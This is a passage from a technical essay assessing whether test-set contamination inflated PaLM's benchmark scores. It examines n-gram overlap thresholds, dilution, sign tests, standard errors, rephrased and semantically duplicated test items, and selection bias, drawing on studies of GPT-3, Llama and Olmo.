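The Llama 2 team pursued both aims by using two thresholds instead of one. It called an item clean if less than 20 percent of its tokens were contaminated, and dirty if at least 80 percent were. It left the doubtful items in between out of both groups so they could not distort either group's score. The team concluded that contamination had affected a benchmark only if the model scored lower on the clean items and higher on the dirty ones.

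GPT-3's rule still works well where there is little overlap. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of how the words in a training corpus affect benchmark scores, used runs of 13 words and repeated its scan with other rules, including PaLM's. In one corpus, only 161 of 36,934 test items shared a run with the training text. Removing all of them took out less than half a percent of the items, so the researchers had little reason to risk a more selective rule. The same rule would have removed most of a benchmark like SQuADv2 if applied to GPT-3's training text.

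Some newer tools combine features of both methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a program that removes test items from the training text before training, as OpenAI had tried to do. Like PaLM's rule, it calculates how much of an item matches, but it looks for matches within one stretch of a single document, so fragments from different pages don't add up. Rare n-grams count for more than common ones, which reduces the effect of stock phrases. The program checks the question first, and considers the answer and the passage only if enough of the question matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, uses the same program with runs of eight tokens for questions, and requires short items to match more closely than long ones. The report notes that the program still can't find paraphrased or translated test items. GPT-3's and PaLM's rules have the same limitation.

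## The case that contamination barely mattered

The PaLM team concluded that leaked test items made little difference to its scores. *SciLitLLM* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to scientific literature, reports the team's conclusion that there was no "meaningful inflation of our reported results".

The evidence is a set of clean and full scores for the ten benchmarks at two model sizes. Singh and colleagues summarise them as ranges of estimated performance gain, which is the full-set score minus the clean-subset score. Reversing the signs gives the clean-minus-full differences:

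| Model | Estimated performance gain | Clean minus full |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | −0.6 to +4.4 | −4.4 to +0.6 |
| PaLM 540B | −5.8 to +3.5 | −3.5 to +5.8 |

A negative number in the last column suggests inflation. A positive number means the model did better without the flagged items, and leaked answers can't explain that. The large model's clean score ranges from 3.5 points below its full score, on the benchmark where inflation looks worst, to 5.8 points above it.

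### How reliable the figures are

Singh and colleagues call these results approximate, and their table contains mistakes. Besides the wrong run length mentioned earlier, it labels the large model "405B" instead of 540B. The column for the share of flagged items is also unreliable. For GPT-3, it lists 89 to 93 percent for DROP and PIQA, but OpenAI reported 29 percent for PIQA. The 89 may come from the wrong column, since GPT-3 answered 89.9 percent of the flagged PIQA items correctly.

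The score differences seem more trustworthy than the shares of flagged items, which *SciLitLLM* puts at 20 to 75 percent and Singh and colleagues put at 20 to 85 percent. For GPT-3, the table's gains of 3 and 7 points on PIQA and DROP and its lowest value of −9.8 match OpenAI's figures. The lowest value for the model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, −10.6, also matches that paper's DROP scores. The PaLM ranges for score differences are therefore probably about right.

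Neither account breaks the PaLM differences down by benchmark, so it is unclear which benchmark produced the difference of 5.8 or whether the other differences were close to zero.

The English benchmark results also leave out translation, where the PaLM team made a similar comparison. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) describes a gap of 2.6 BLEU points between the full and clean scores from German into English, in line with the gaps in the PaLM report. According to that paper, the PaLM team offered some evidence that memorisation was not the cause, but the amount of inflation remained unclear. The claim that contamination barely mattered is therefore best read as applying only to the English benchmarks.

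### Why the results look reassuring

The PaLM team chose the ten benchmarks because they seemed most at risk of contamination. If leaks had raised PaLM's scores, these benchmarks should show it most clearly, but the largest apparent inflation for the 540B model was only 3.5 points.

The rule also flagged at least 20 percent of the items in each of PaLM's ten benchmarks, enough for an effect to show. In OpenAI's results for GPT-3, the clean score was within about 1 percent of the full score in 27 of the 42 rows, but in 12 of those 27, fewer than a tenth of the items were flagged, so removing them could hardly have changed the score.

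The mixed signs are a further reason to doubt that memorisation affected the scores. Recalling answers should raise the score on flagged items and so push every difference in the negative direction, but at both model sizes at least one benchmark had a positive difference. Something else, such as chance or a difference in difficulty, must have produced the positive differences, including one of 5.8 points for the large model. Such causes could presumably also produce a difference of 3.5 points in the opposite direction, so memorisation isn't needed to explain that result.

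Comparing PaLM models of different sizes also suggests that memorisation had little effect. Larger models generally memorise more, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on a leaked test rose with both model size and the number of copies. If memorisation caused PaLM's negative differences, they should be larger in the 540-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the worst drop was 4.4 points for the small model and 3.5 for the large one.

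OpenAI's team had already argued this way about GPT-3. It saw no noticeable difference between the shifts for its large and small models, and it thought the small ones were unlikely to be memorising. It also considered whether memorisation had raised the scores while easier clean items hid the effect. The team thought this improbable because so many of the shifts were close to zero, and the two effects were unlikely to cancel out each time.

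Later comparisons of clean and full scores often gave the same result. In *DataComp-LM*, a 7-billion-parameter model scored similarly on the full and clean versions of most benchmarks, and the change in score had no clear relation to the amount of contamination. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports high contamination on SQuAD without any gain in performance. *SciLitLLM* cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where 73 percent of the items in a US history exam were contaminated but the clean score was almost the same as the full one.

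This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these teams used the same kind of comparison. If that comparison tends to miss inflated scores, it will miss them for many models.

### How a large benefit can disappear in the average

The method's most obvious weakness is dilution. The difference between the full and clean scores is only the share of flagged items times the model's advantage on them, so a 10-point advantage on 20 percent of the items adds just 2 points. The same difference can therefore stand for very different advantages on the flagged items. This is what PaLM 540B's worst result, 3.5 points, would imply for different flagged shares:

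| Share of items flagged | Advantage on flagged items |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5 points |
| 50% | 7.0 points |
| 75% | 4.7 points |
| 85% | 4.1 points |

A 4-point advantage might be due to chance or a slight difference in difficulty, but a 17.5-point advantage would be hard to dismiss, at least on a large benchmark. Readers can't tell which the PaLM team found without knowing what share of the benchmark was flagged.

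GPT-3 scored 86.2 percent on the flagged HellaSwag items and 79.2 percent on the clean ones. Only 152 of the 10,042 items were flagged, so this 7-point advantage, whatever its cause, raised the full score by just 0.1 points. That is too small to notice by comparing the clean and full scores.

*SciLitLLM* has a less extreme example. It compares full and clean scores on a scientific-literature benchmark and describes the differences as minimal. In the materials-science part, 12.5 percent of the items were contaminated. The smaller of the two models scored 52.5 on the full set and 50.7 on the clean set. Dividing the 1.8-point difference by 0.125 suggests an advantage of about 14 points on the contaminated items. The larger model scored 1.1 points lower on the full set than on the clean one, which suggests a disadvantage of about 9 points. These are rough estimates because the published scores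 are averages over several tasks. Such a large swing between two related models looks more like noise than memorisation, but it isn't visible in the small differences between the full and clean scores.

The share of items flagged in the PaLM study limits how large an advantage on those items can accompany a small difference between the full and clean scores. With at least 20 percent of the items flagged, the advantage is at most five times that difference. A 0.5-point difference would therefore mean an advantage of no more than 2.5 points.

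However, this limit applies to the flagged items as a group, which can include harmless ones. Suppose the rule flags 20 percent of a benchmark, but only a quarter of the flagged items leaked with their answers. If the model scores 40 points higher on the leaked items, its average advantage across all the flagged items is 10 points, and the full score rises by only 2.

The PaLM team's conclusion could therefore mean either of two things:

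- The reported benchmark scores were not much too high.
- PaLM did not benefit on test items that it had seen.

The results are much stronger evidence that contamination barely changed the total score than that it gave no benefit on particular items, because a benefit on a few items can be diluted in the total. How much a small error in the total matters depends on the size of PaLM's lead. An inflation of 3.5 points would be serious if PaLM led by 2 points, but unimportant if it led by 15.

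The second claim is also hard to test because exposure can leave traces that don't affect the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a single copy of the test set in the training text lowered a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, below what they estimated any amount of training on the clean text could achieve. Yet scores in the same experiments hardly changed until the training text contained more than about ten copies.

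### How much the signs can prove

If contamination had no effect and clean and flagged items were equally hard, each benchmark would be as likely to show a positive difference as a negative one, so the signs would be like ten coin tosses. A sign test shows how lopsided the result has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Negative differences out of ten | Probability of at least this many by chance |
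|---|---|
| 7 | 17.2% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| 9 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

By the usual 5 percent standard, at least nine of the ten differences would have to be negative. This test could easily miss real inflation. Suppose leaks had raised the scores, but chance sometimes reversed the sign, so that each benchmark had an 80 percent probability of showing a negative difference. Nine or more negatives would then turn up only 38 percent of the time. In most such studies, researchers would see mixed signs and might conclude that contamination had no effect.

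An even split would be more informative. If each benchmark again had an 80 percent chance of a negative difference, five or fewer negatives would occur only about 3 percent of the time, so an even split would count against inflation common across the benchmarks. But the ranges from Singh and colleagues only show that each model had at least one difference of each sign. They are also consistent with nine negatives and one positive, which would be significant evidence for inflation.

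The ten benchmarks also provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Winograd and WSC test the same skill in much the same way, and the two ARC benchmarks come from one collection of questions. A quirk in how the rule applies to one benchmark in a pair will probably affect the other too.

Counting signs also ignores the size of the differences. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the model scored 4.6 percent on the full ReCoRD set and 4.5 percent on the clean subset, which counts as one negative sign, the same as PaLM 8B's drop of 4.4 points. The paper's results table lists the 0.1-point drop as −2.7 percent because it divides the difference by the full score, which can make a negligible difference look serious when the score is low.

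The positive differences show that chance or item difficulty could account for PaLM's negative results, but the same causes could also have hidden real inflation. If leaks had added 3 points to a benchmark's full score, but the clean items happened to be easier by enough to offset this, the difference would have been zero. OpenAI's answer is that this is unlikely when so many shifts are close to zero. Checking that for PaLM requires the individual results, because a range from −3.5 to +5.8 doesn't show that most of the differences were small.

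### Noise in small benchmarks

Chance matters most in benchmarks with few items. GPT-3's results on Winograd show how much. The model scored 90.2 percent on 164 flagged items and 86.2 percent on 109 clean ones, a gap of 4 points. The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error, which is roughly how far a result would typically move if the researchers drew another set of similar items. For a score *p* on *n* items it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.3 points for the flagged group and 3.3 for the clean one. For the gap between them it is

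√(2.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.0 points

The gap is no bigger than its own standard error. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true advantage could be anywhere from −4 to +12 points. Even on Winograd, where OpenAI had found test problems in the training text, the result is consistent with either a large benefit or none.

CB is smaller still, with 56 items, so each answer is worth 1.8 points. GPT-3's rule flagged four of them, and the model got all four right, along with 41 of the 52 clean ones. Its full score was 80.4 percent and its clean score 78.8, a difference of −1.6. If it had missed just one of the flagged items, its full score would have been 78.6 and the difference would have been slightly positive.

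A similar calculation shows how precise the comparison could have been on each of PaLM's ten benchmarks. If a model scores *p* on *N* items and the rule flags a share *f* of them, the standard error of the clean-minus-full difference is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × *f*/(1 − *f*) )

The next table assumes that the rule flags half the items and that the model answers 80 percent correctly. The item counts come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, and PaLM's may have differed slightly. The last column shows the smallest advantage on flagged items that would stand out from chance, at two standard errors.

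| Benchmark | Items | Standard error of clean minus full | Advantage on flagged items that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 5.3 points | 21 points |
| WSC | 104 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Winograd | 273 | 2.4 | 10 |
| ARC-challenge | 1,144 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| ARC-easy | 2,268 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA | 7,993 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
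| SQuADv2 | 11,873 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The three smallest benchmarks are all among the five with heavy contamination. These are the benchmarks where it would be most useful to know whether leaks helped, but they have too few items to detect anything but a very large effect. If the rule flagged 75 percent of the items instead of half, fewer clean items would remain and the standard errors would be 1.7 times as large.

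This may also explain the most surprising number in PaLM's results, a clean score 5.8 points above the full score. That gap would be close to one standard error on CB, which is not unusual, but 13 standard errors on TriviaQA, which chance could not explain. The range is compatible with the gap coming from either benchmark.

The large benchmarks count in PaLM's favour. If LAMBADA and TriviaQA had many flagged items and differences near zero, that would be fairly good evidence that the flagged items gave PaLM a small advantage at most. SQuADv2 is larger still, but its items may have been flagged only because their passages were copied. A few results from benchmarks like LAMBADA and TriviaQA would therefore be stronger evidence than the signs of all ten differences together.

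Later teams built tests for chance into their methods. The *Llama 2* team accepted an effect only if all four groups it compared scored more than two standard errors from what it would expect without contamination. Only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU showed such an effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* leaves out estimates for benchmarks with too few clean or contaminated items, or with erratic results. Singh and colleagues divide each estimated gain by a standard error and warn that their method gives no usable signal when either group is very small.

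These rules protect against false alarms, but they don't make small benchmarks more informative. When the test finds no inflation in a benchmark's score, there may be none, or the test may have had too few items to detect it. The accounts of PaLM's study give no standard errors, so a reader can't tell which of its small differences are precise estimates and which are imprecise ones that happened to fall near zero.

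### Comparing the two model sizes

The argument from model size avoids the problem with difficulty. If a benchmark's clean items happen to be harder, they are harder for both models, so comparing the two should help separate difficulty from memorisation. This only works if the comparison uses the same benchmark for both models.

The ranges compare only the extremes. PaLM 8B's largest drop, 4.4 points, and PaLM 540B's, 3.5 points, may come from different benchmarks. The large model could have shown more apparent inflation than the small one on nine of the ten benchmarks and still produced these ranges. That isn't especially likely, but it's possible, so the ranges alone can't show that the large model was no more affected.

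Even if the differences were the same at both sizes on every benchmark, the simplest explanation would be that neither model had memorised anything useful and the differences came from chance or difficulty, but both could also have memorised the same amount. The argument treats the small model, which has 8 billion parameters, as a control that can't memorise much. In the translation experiments of Kocyigit and colleagues, however, a model of that size gained up to 30 BLEU points from leaked test items. OpenAI's comparison for PIQA has a similar weakness, because a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 still has about 7 billion parameters.

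A third explanation is that the large model had memorised more but had less to gain from it. Recalling an answer raises a model's score only if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of the questions unaided and recalls the answers to a share *m* of the flagged ones, whether or not it could have solved them. Its score on flagged items is then *p* + *m*(1 − *p*), so its advantage over the clean items is *m*(1 − *p*).

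| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer unaided | 50% | 80% |
| Flagged answers it recalls | 20% | 50% |
| Score on clean items | 50% | 80% |
| Score on flagged items | 60% | 90% |
| Advantage on flagged items | 10 points | 10 points |

In this invented example, the large model has memorised two and a half times as many answers as the small one, yet comparing clean and full scores gives the same result for both. If the large model could answer 90 percent of the questions unaided and still recalled half of the flagged answers, its advantage would be only 5 points, and it would look less affected than the small model. Singh and colleagues suspect that something like this happened on TriviaQA, one of PaLM's ten benchmarks, where larger Llama models seemed to benefit less from contamination than smaller ones.

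One way to allow for this is to divide the advantage on flagged items by the share of clean items the model gets wrong. In the example, that gives 10/50 = 20 percent for the small model and 10/20 = 50 percent for the large one, which match the amounts they had memorised. The calculation requires separate clean and flagged scores for each model on each benchmark, and it works only if the two groups of items are equally hard.

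## Whether the 70% rule missed items that helped the model

Another possible explanation for the small differences between PaLM's clean and full scores is that the 70 percent rule missed many leaked items that helped the model. These items would have stayed in the clean subset and raised its score too. Singh and colleagues suspect that mistakes of this kind made contamination look harmless in the reports on several well-known models, including PaLM.

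### One changed word

The 70% rule can miss a leaked question if a single word is changed, as the 27-word example showed. If a web page contains the question and its answer but has a different 13th word, only 60 percent of the question's 8-grams match, so the item counts as clean. Inserting an extra word in the middle breaks seven 8-grams and leaves 65 percent matching, which is also below the cutoff.

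If a 27-word item appears in the training data with one word changed, the 70% rule misses it when that word is any of the 15 from the 7th to the 21st. In items of 15 words or fewer, a single change can leave no matching 8-gram. Trivia questions and pronoun puzzles like those in Winograd are often this short, while a long reading passage would still be flagged after one changed word.

Missed items hide more of the inflation when leaks are common. Suppose a rule catches a share *r* of the leaked items and flags no harmless ones, all items are equally hard, and a share *L* of the benchmark has leaked. The clean-minus-full difference then reveals only this share of the true inflation:

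*r*(1 − *L*) / (1 − *rL*)

If the rule catches half of the leaked items, the results are:

| Items that leaked | Items flagged | Share of the inflation that the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% |
| 40% | 20% | 38% |
| 60% | 30% | 29% |
| 80% | 40% | 17% |

In the second row, leaked items make up a quarter of the supposedly clean subset, and an eight-point inflation would look like three points. PaLM's rule flagged at least 20 percent of every benchmark the team split, so if it missed as many leaked items as it caught, the comparison could have hidden a lot of inflation.

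### Choosing the threshold by its effect

Singh and colleagues tried to find out which overlap rules pick out the items that help a model. They compared four ways of giving each item an overlap score between 0 and 1. They counted tokens, but counting words is enough to show how the four measures treat the edited 27-word question:

| Measure | What the score is | Score of the edited question |
|---|---|---|
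| PaLM's | Share of the item's 8-grams that match | 60% |
| GPT-3's, as the researchers rebuilt it | Share of the item's words inside a matching run | 96% |
| Llama 2's | The same, with an optional allowance for substituted words | At least 96% |
| Longest match, their own | Length of the longest matching run, as a share of the item | 52% |

They applied these measures to 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four were Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

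For each model and benchmark, the researchers tried a range of thresholds and calculated the estimated performance gain at each one. They divided each gain by a standard error and kept the threshold with the highest result. If the threshold is too high, items that helped the model stay in the clean subset and shrink the estimated gain. If it is too low, the flagged group fills with harmless items that share only stock phrases with the training text. One maths problem, for example, matched the training text only in the words "a mosaic with chips of".

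The estimated gains were much larger than PaLM's. The largest Llama model gained an estimated 18 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. It gained an estimated 10 points or more on each of HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points where there was an effect. The best thresholds ranged from 0.04 to 0.40, and most were below 0.25.

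Under the longest-match measure, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a statistically significant gain, compared with 37 under PaLM's type of measure. COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, showed no significant gain under any measure, even though up to about half of their items had some overlap and the researchers were free to choose the threshold.

The larger Llama models seemed to benefit more from contamination than the smaller ones on MMLU, HumanEval and MATH, but less on HellaSwag, PIQA and TriviaQA.

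### How far the criticism applies to PaLM

Singh and colleagues also tested how long a matching run should be and how often it should occur in the training text. Runs of eight tokens worked better than runs of 10, 13 or 20 on almost every benchmark. On PIQA, 67.9 percent of the items contained at least one matching run of eight tokens, but only 33.8 percent contained a run of ten. The extra items increased the estimated gain for the largest Llama model. Ignoring runs that occurred only once in the training text also caused the measures to miss items that seemed to help the models.

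The researchers cite these two results as evidence that earlier studies, including PaLM's, were too strict. But PaLM's team used 8-grams and counted a single occurrence as a match, which are the settings the results support. The criticism therefore applies only to PaLM's 70 percent threshold.

PaLM's 70% threshold is even further from the recommended ones than it looks, because most of the best thresholds were for measures that count tokens rather than 8-grams. In a 27-word item, a threshold of 0.40 of the words requires 11 matching words, while PaLM's rule requires 21 if they come from a single copied stretch. At a threshold of 0.10, one eight-token match flags any item shorter than 80 tokens, so for short items the study's preferred settings work much like GPT-3's single-match rule.

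A lower threshold would also catch the edited question. Its longest matching run is 52 percent of its length, so the longest-match measure flags it at any threshold in the study's best range. Allowing for substituted words adds little once the threshold is that low. When Singh and colleagues allowed up to five substitutions, the items' contamination scores rose slightly, but their ranking hardly changed.

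It is much less clear that a lower threshold would have changed PaLM's results. The study did not test any PaLM model, and only one of its 13 benchmarks, TriviaQA, was also among PaLM's ten. On TriviaQA, the researchers found a significant gain for six of the seven models using PaLM's type of measure when they could choose its threshold, and for all seven using longest-match. Most of the other cases that only longest-match detected were in mathematics, programming and MMLU. The comparison of 54 with 37 is therefore weak evidence of how PaLM's type of measure would perform on PaLM's ten benchmarks.

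GPT-3's results offer a partial check, because OpenAI tested all ten of these benchmarks and flagged an item after a single match. In the overview by Singh and colleagues, GPT-3's estimated gain was no more than 2.8 points on any of them. If PaLM's differences were small mainly because of its threshold, OpenAI's much lower threshold might have produced larger ones. The check is weak for ARC and CB, where OpenAI flagged few items. It is also limited because OpenAI often required matches longer than eight words and the two models had different training text.

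*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* reports an advantage on ARC using a different kind of matching. The search looked for web pages that contained each question and its answer. It allowed for inserted phrases and different word forms because exact matching had often missed copies, but it still required a high overlap score, above 0.75. Llama 2 70B scored 11 points higher on the contaminated ARC items than on the clean ones, and the 7B model scored 6 points higher. There was no consistent advantage on MMLU. A strict threshold can therefore reveal a large gap if the matching tolerates small edits, although the ARC result doesn't prove that the model recalled the answers.

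### Easy items can look like leaked ones

If easy questions tend to use common phrases, a low threshold will flag them, and the model will do better on the flagged items even if it has memorised nothing. Choosing the threshold with the strongest effect could therefore favour one that flags easy items. Singh and colleagues concede that searching through unsuitable measures carries this risk, but they think such a measure would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks. That is reasonable, though easy questions could use common phrases on several benchmarks.

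Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes a false alarm more likely. However, the test is stricter than it looks, because the researchers divided each gain by the standard error of the clean score alone. That is larger than the standard error of the difference between the clean and full scores, since the full set includes the clean items. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gains found by longest-match averaged 12 standard errors, far too many to be luck. On HumanEval and MBPP, two programming benchmarks, they averaged 2.6 and 2.3, so luck in choosing the threshold could explain some of those results.

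Nevertheless, flagged and clean questions seem most likely to differ in difficulty on BIG-Bench Hard. Its 23 tasks range from evaluating logical expressions to sorting words alphabetically, and questions within a task often share wording. An overlap rule could therefore flag whole tasks and leave others clean. If the flagged tasks were easier, a 25-point gain could appear without any memorisation.

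The study sometimes accepts a small overlap as a match, as one of its own examples shows. A GSM8K problem asks how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest match in the training text mentioned 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped, though they admit that a single case is hard to judge. The simpler explanation is that larger models are better at arithmetic, since the matching phrase has the wrong number of cars and doesn't give away the answer.

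The study makes a good case that a fixed threshold of 70 percent can hide large gaps between clean and flagged items, but a weaker one that memorisation caused those gaps. PaLM's team could have checked the first point without retraining the model, by moving the threshold and recalculating the scores. If the difference had stayed near zero from 10 to 90 percent, the choice of 70 percent would hardly have mattered. The later accounts of PaLM's study describe no such check.

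### Copies in different words

Lowering the threshold doesn't help when someone has rewritten the entire question. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword test items until a standard overlap check no longer flagged them. One example is a 52-word GSM8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. The original and reworded versions share no run longer than four words, so the problem would score zero under PaLM's rule.

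The researchers then trained models on the reworded tests and gave them the originals:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

A model trained on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and options still scored 80.9 on the English originals. In a separate test on three MMLU subjects, a search for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded or translated items.

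PaLM probably gained far less than these models did. For MMLU, Yang and colleagues trained the models on the reworded test for 16 passes, whereas PaLM's 780 billion training tokens would have contained only stray copies. Model size may also matter. The much smaller models of Schaeffer and colleagues lost almost all their advantage when the test problems were reworded, so recalling an answer from different wording may require a more capable model.

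Reworded items also appear in ordinary training data. Yang and colleagues found rewritten versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of computer code, and of 14 in a 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama, a public training corpus. For MMLU, the two training sets they checked contained versions of about 0.5 percent of the questions. Programming exercises are probably an extreme case because so many people set and solve the same basic tasks.

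### "Soft contamination"

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger search, which covered the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish the text they train it on. The researchers looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that could teach a model to solve a test item even if the wording is completely different. They call training on these examples soft contamination.

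They searched 1 percent of the text from Olmo 3's main training and all the data from its later training stages. They turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training passages closest to each test item. They then used a language model to check whether the closest passages were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the problems in a benchmark from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

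Standard text-matching filters caught few of these duplicates. GPT-3's 13-word rule would have removed 6.1 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.1 percent of the MBPP duplicates. All the tested methods together would have removed only 10.9 and 0.6 percent. The researchers didn't test PaLM's rule, but it would probably have done no better, because it usually needs a longer copied stretch than GPT-3's.

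However, the definition is very broad. In 63 percent of the Codeforces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but were solved by the same algorithm. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A student who practised the second problem and then solved the first would have learned something, and few people would call that cheating.

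The narrower categories are more relevant to PaLM's rule. About 15 percent of the Codeforces pairs were nearly word-for-word copies with enough changes to escape standard filters, and another 10 percent were paraphrases in the same language. So training data does contain lightly edited copies like the 27-word example, at least for programming problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether duplicates raise scores. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They used the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. The semantic duplicates of these mysteries kept the reasoning needed to solve them but changed the story and irrelevant clues. The MBPP duplicates were reworded tasks with different solutions.

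| Benchmark | Training examples | Score before | Items with a duplicate in training | Items without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The MuSR results show that, whatever the threshold, comparing clean and full scores can detect only help with particular items, not help that spreads to the whole benchmark. If a rule flagged exactly the items that had a semantic duplicate in the training data, the clean score would be 87.9 and the full score 87.7. The difference would be only +0.2, although training on the duplicates had raised both scores by about 22 points. Even with exact copies, the difference would be only −0.3.

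Whether this kind of help makes a score misleading depends on what the model learned. Fine-tuning on the MuSR duplicates didn't improve Olmo 3's score on another set of detective stories, which suggests the skill was specific to MuSR. But the model scored close to chance on those stories before and after fine-tuning, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement. Semantic duplicates of MBPP did raise the score on HumanEval, also a programming benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped and in one version lowered the scores.

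The researchers then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. To match that rate for MuSR, they put four duplicates of each of 125 items into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than versions trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the version without duplicates getting worse during training.

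This experiment was less realistic than the word "realistic" suggests. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, and because they duplicated 125 items at once, 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples came from one benchmark. The results are good evidence that ordinary overlap checks can miss a real benefit, but they can't be used to estimate how much PaLM gained.

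### Thresholds after PaLM

For Llama 3, Meta kept PaLM's 8-grams but dropped its fixed 70% threshold. Meta measured the share of each item's tokens that fell inside matching 8-grams and, following Singh and colleagues, chose for each benchmark the threshold that gave the largest significant gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, this method flagged 95 percent of the items and produced an estimated gain of 41 points for the largest model. With so few clean items left, the gap may largely reflect which tasks those items came from. For MMLU and HumanEval, 8-grams matched so much of the text that Meta couldn't get a usable estimate.

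Xu and colleagues instead returned to fixed limits, using Llama 2's 20 and 80 percent. They took a 50-character string starting at each word of an item and calculated the percentage of these strings that occurred in the corpus. They labelled items that scored between the two limits suspicious. If its words average about five letters, the edited 27-word question would score a little over 50 percent and be labelled suspicious, whereas PaLM's rule puts it in the clean subset.

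The high limit for dirty items produces few false positives. When Xu and colleagues had a language model check the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, it classified only 1 percent as accidental matches, mostly very short questions. A high limit can still flag many items, since about a third of the ARC questions they sampled were dirty in that corpus.

HellaSwag shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Xu and colleagues found no dirty items among the 1,000 they sampled, in any of the four corpora they report. Singh and colleagues, with thresholds of 0.17 to 0.26, estimated a gain from contamination of at least 10 points for the largest Llama model. The training texts differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer would conclude that HellaSwag was safe after looking only for nearly complete copies, and would mark its score as suspect after looking for fragments.

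Most developers have used only text matching to remove test items before training. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the methods that developers disclosed for models from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. The run lengths used for matching ranged from 10 to 20, all longer than PaLM's eight. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for similar meaning, and it gave no details.

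## Whether clean and flagged items are equally hard

Even if a rule flagged exactly the leaked items, comparing clean and full scores could still give the wrong answer. The comparison is valid only if the model would have scored the same on clean and flagged items had nothing leaked. But one group may be harder than the other for reasons unrelated to memorisation, a problem researchers call selection bias.

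### How difficulty can hide memorisation or imitate it

Suppose 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, and a rule flags exactly those 400. The model answers 70 percent of the clean questions correctly. The flagged questions are harder, and without the leak it would have answered 65 percent of them correctly, but remembered answers raise that to 70 percent. Its clean and full scores are therefore both 70 percent, even though the leak raised its full score by 2 points, from 680 correct answers to 700.

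If the flagged questions are 5 points easier than the clean ones and the model has memorised nothing, it could score 70 percent on the clean questions, 75 percent on the flagged ones and 72 percent on the full set. The difference of −2 points between the clean and full scores looks like inflation, even though memorisation has not raised the full score.

| Case (clean score 70% throughout) | Flagged score without memory | Flagged score as measured | Full score | Clean minus full | True inflation |
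|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged items harder, memory helps | 65% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 2 points |
| Flagged items easier, no memory | 75% | 75% | 72% | −2 | 0 |
| Equal difficulty, memory helps | 70% | 75% | 72% | −2 | 2 points |

The last two cases look the same to anyone who has only the measured scores. If the flagged items are *h* points harder than the clean ones and memory adds *m* points to them, then

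clean − full = (share of items flagged) × (*h* − *m*)

The study measures the left-hand side and the share, so the equation still has two unknowns. Flagging items more accurately doesn't solve this. Singh and colleagues choose the threshold by its effect, but that doesn't solve it either, because it can favour easy items.

Clean and flagged items are likely to differ in difficulty for ordinary reasons. A trivia question about a famous person is more likely to be on the web than one about an obscure person, and it is also easier for a model to answer because the rest of its training data contains more about famous people. The flagging rule can also matter. Under GPT-3's single-match rule, long items are more likely to be flagged because they have more chances to match, and they may also be harder.

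OpenAI's team acknowledged this problem for GPT-3 but argued that, with so many shifts close to zero, the two effects would have had to cancel out repeatedly.

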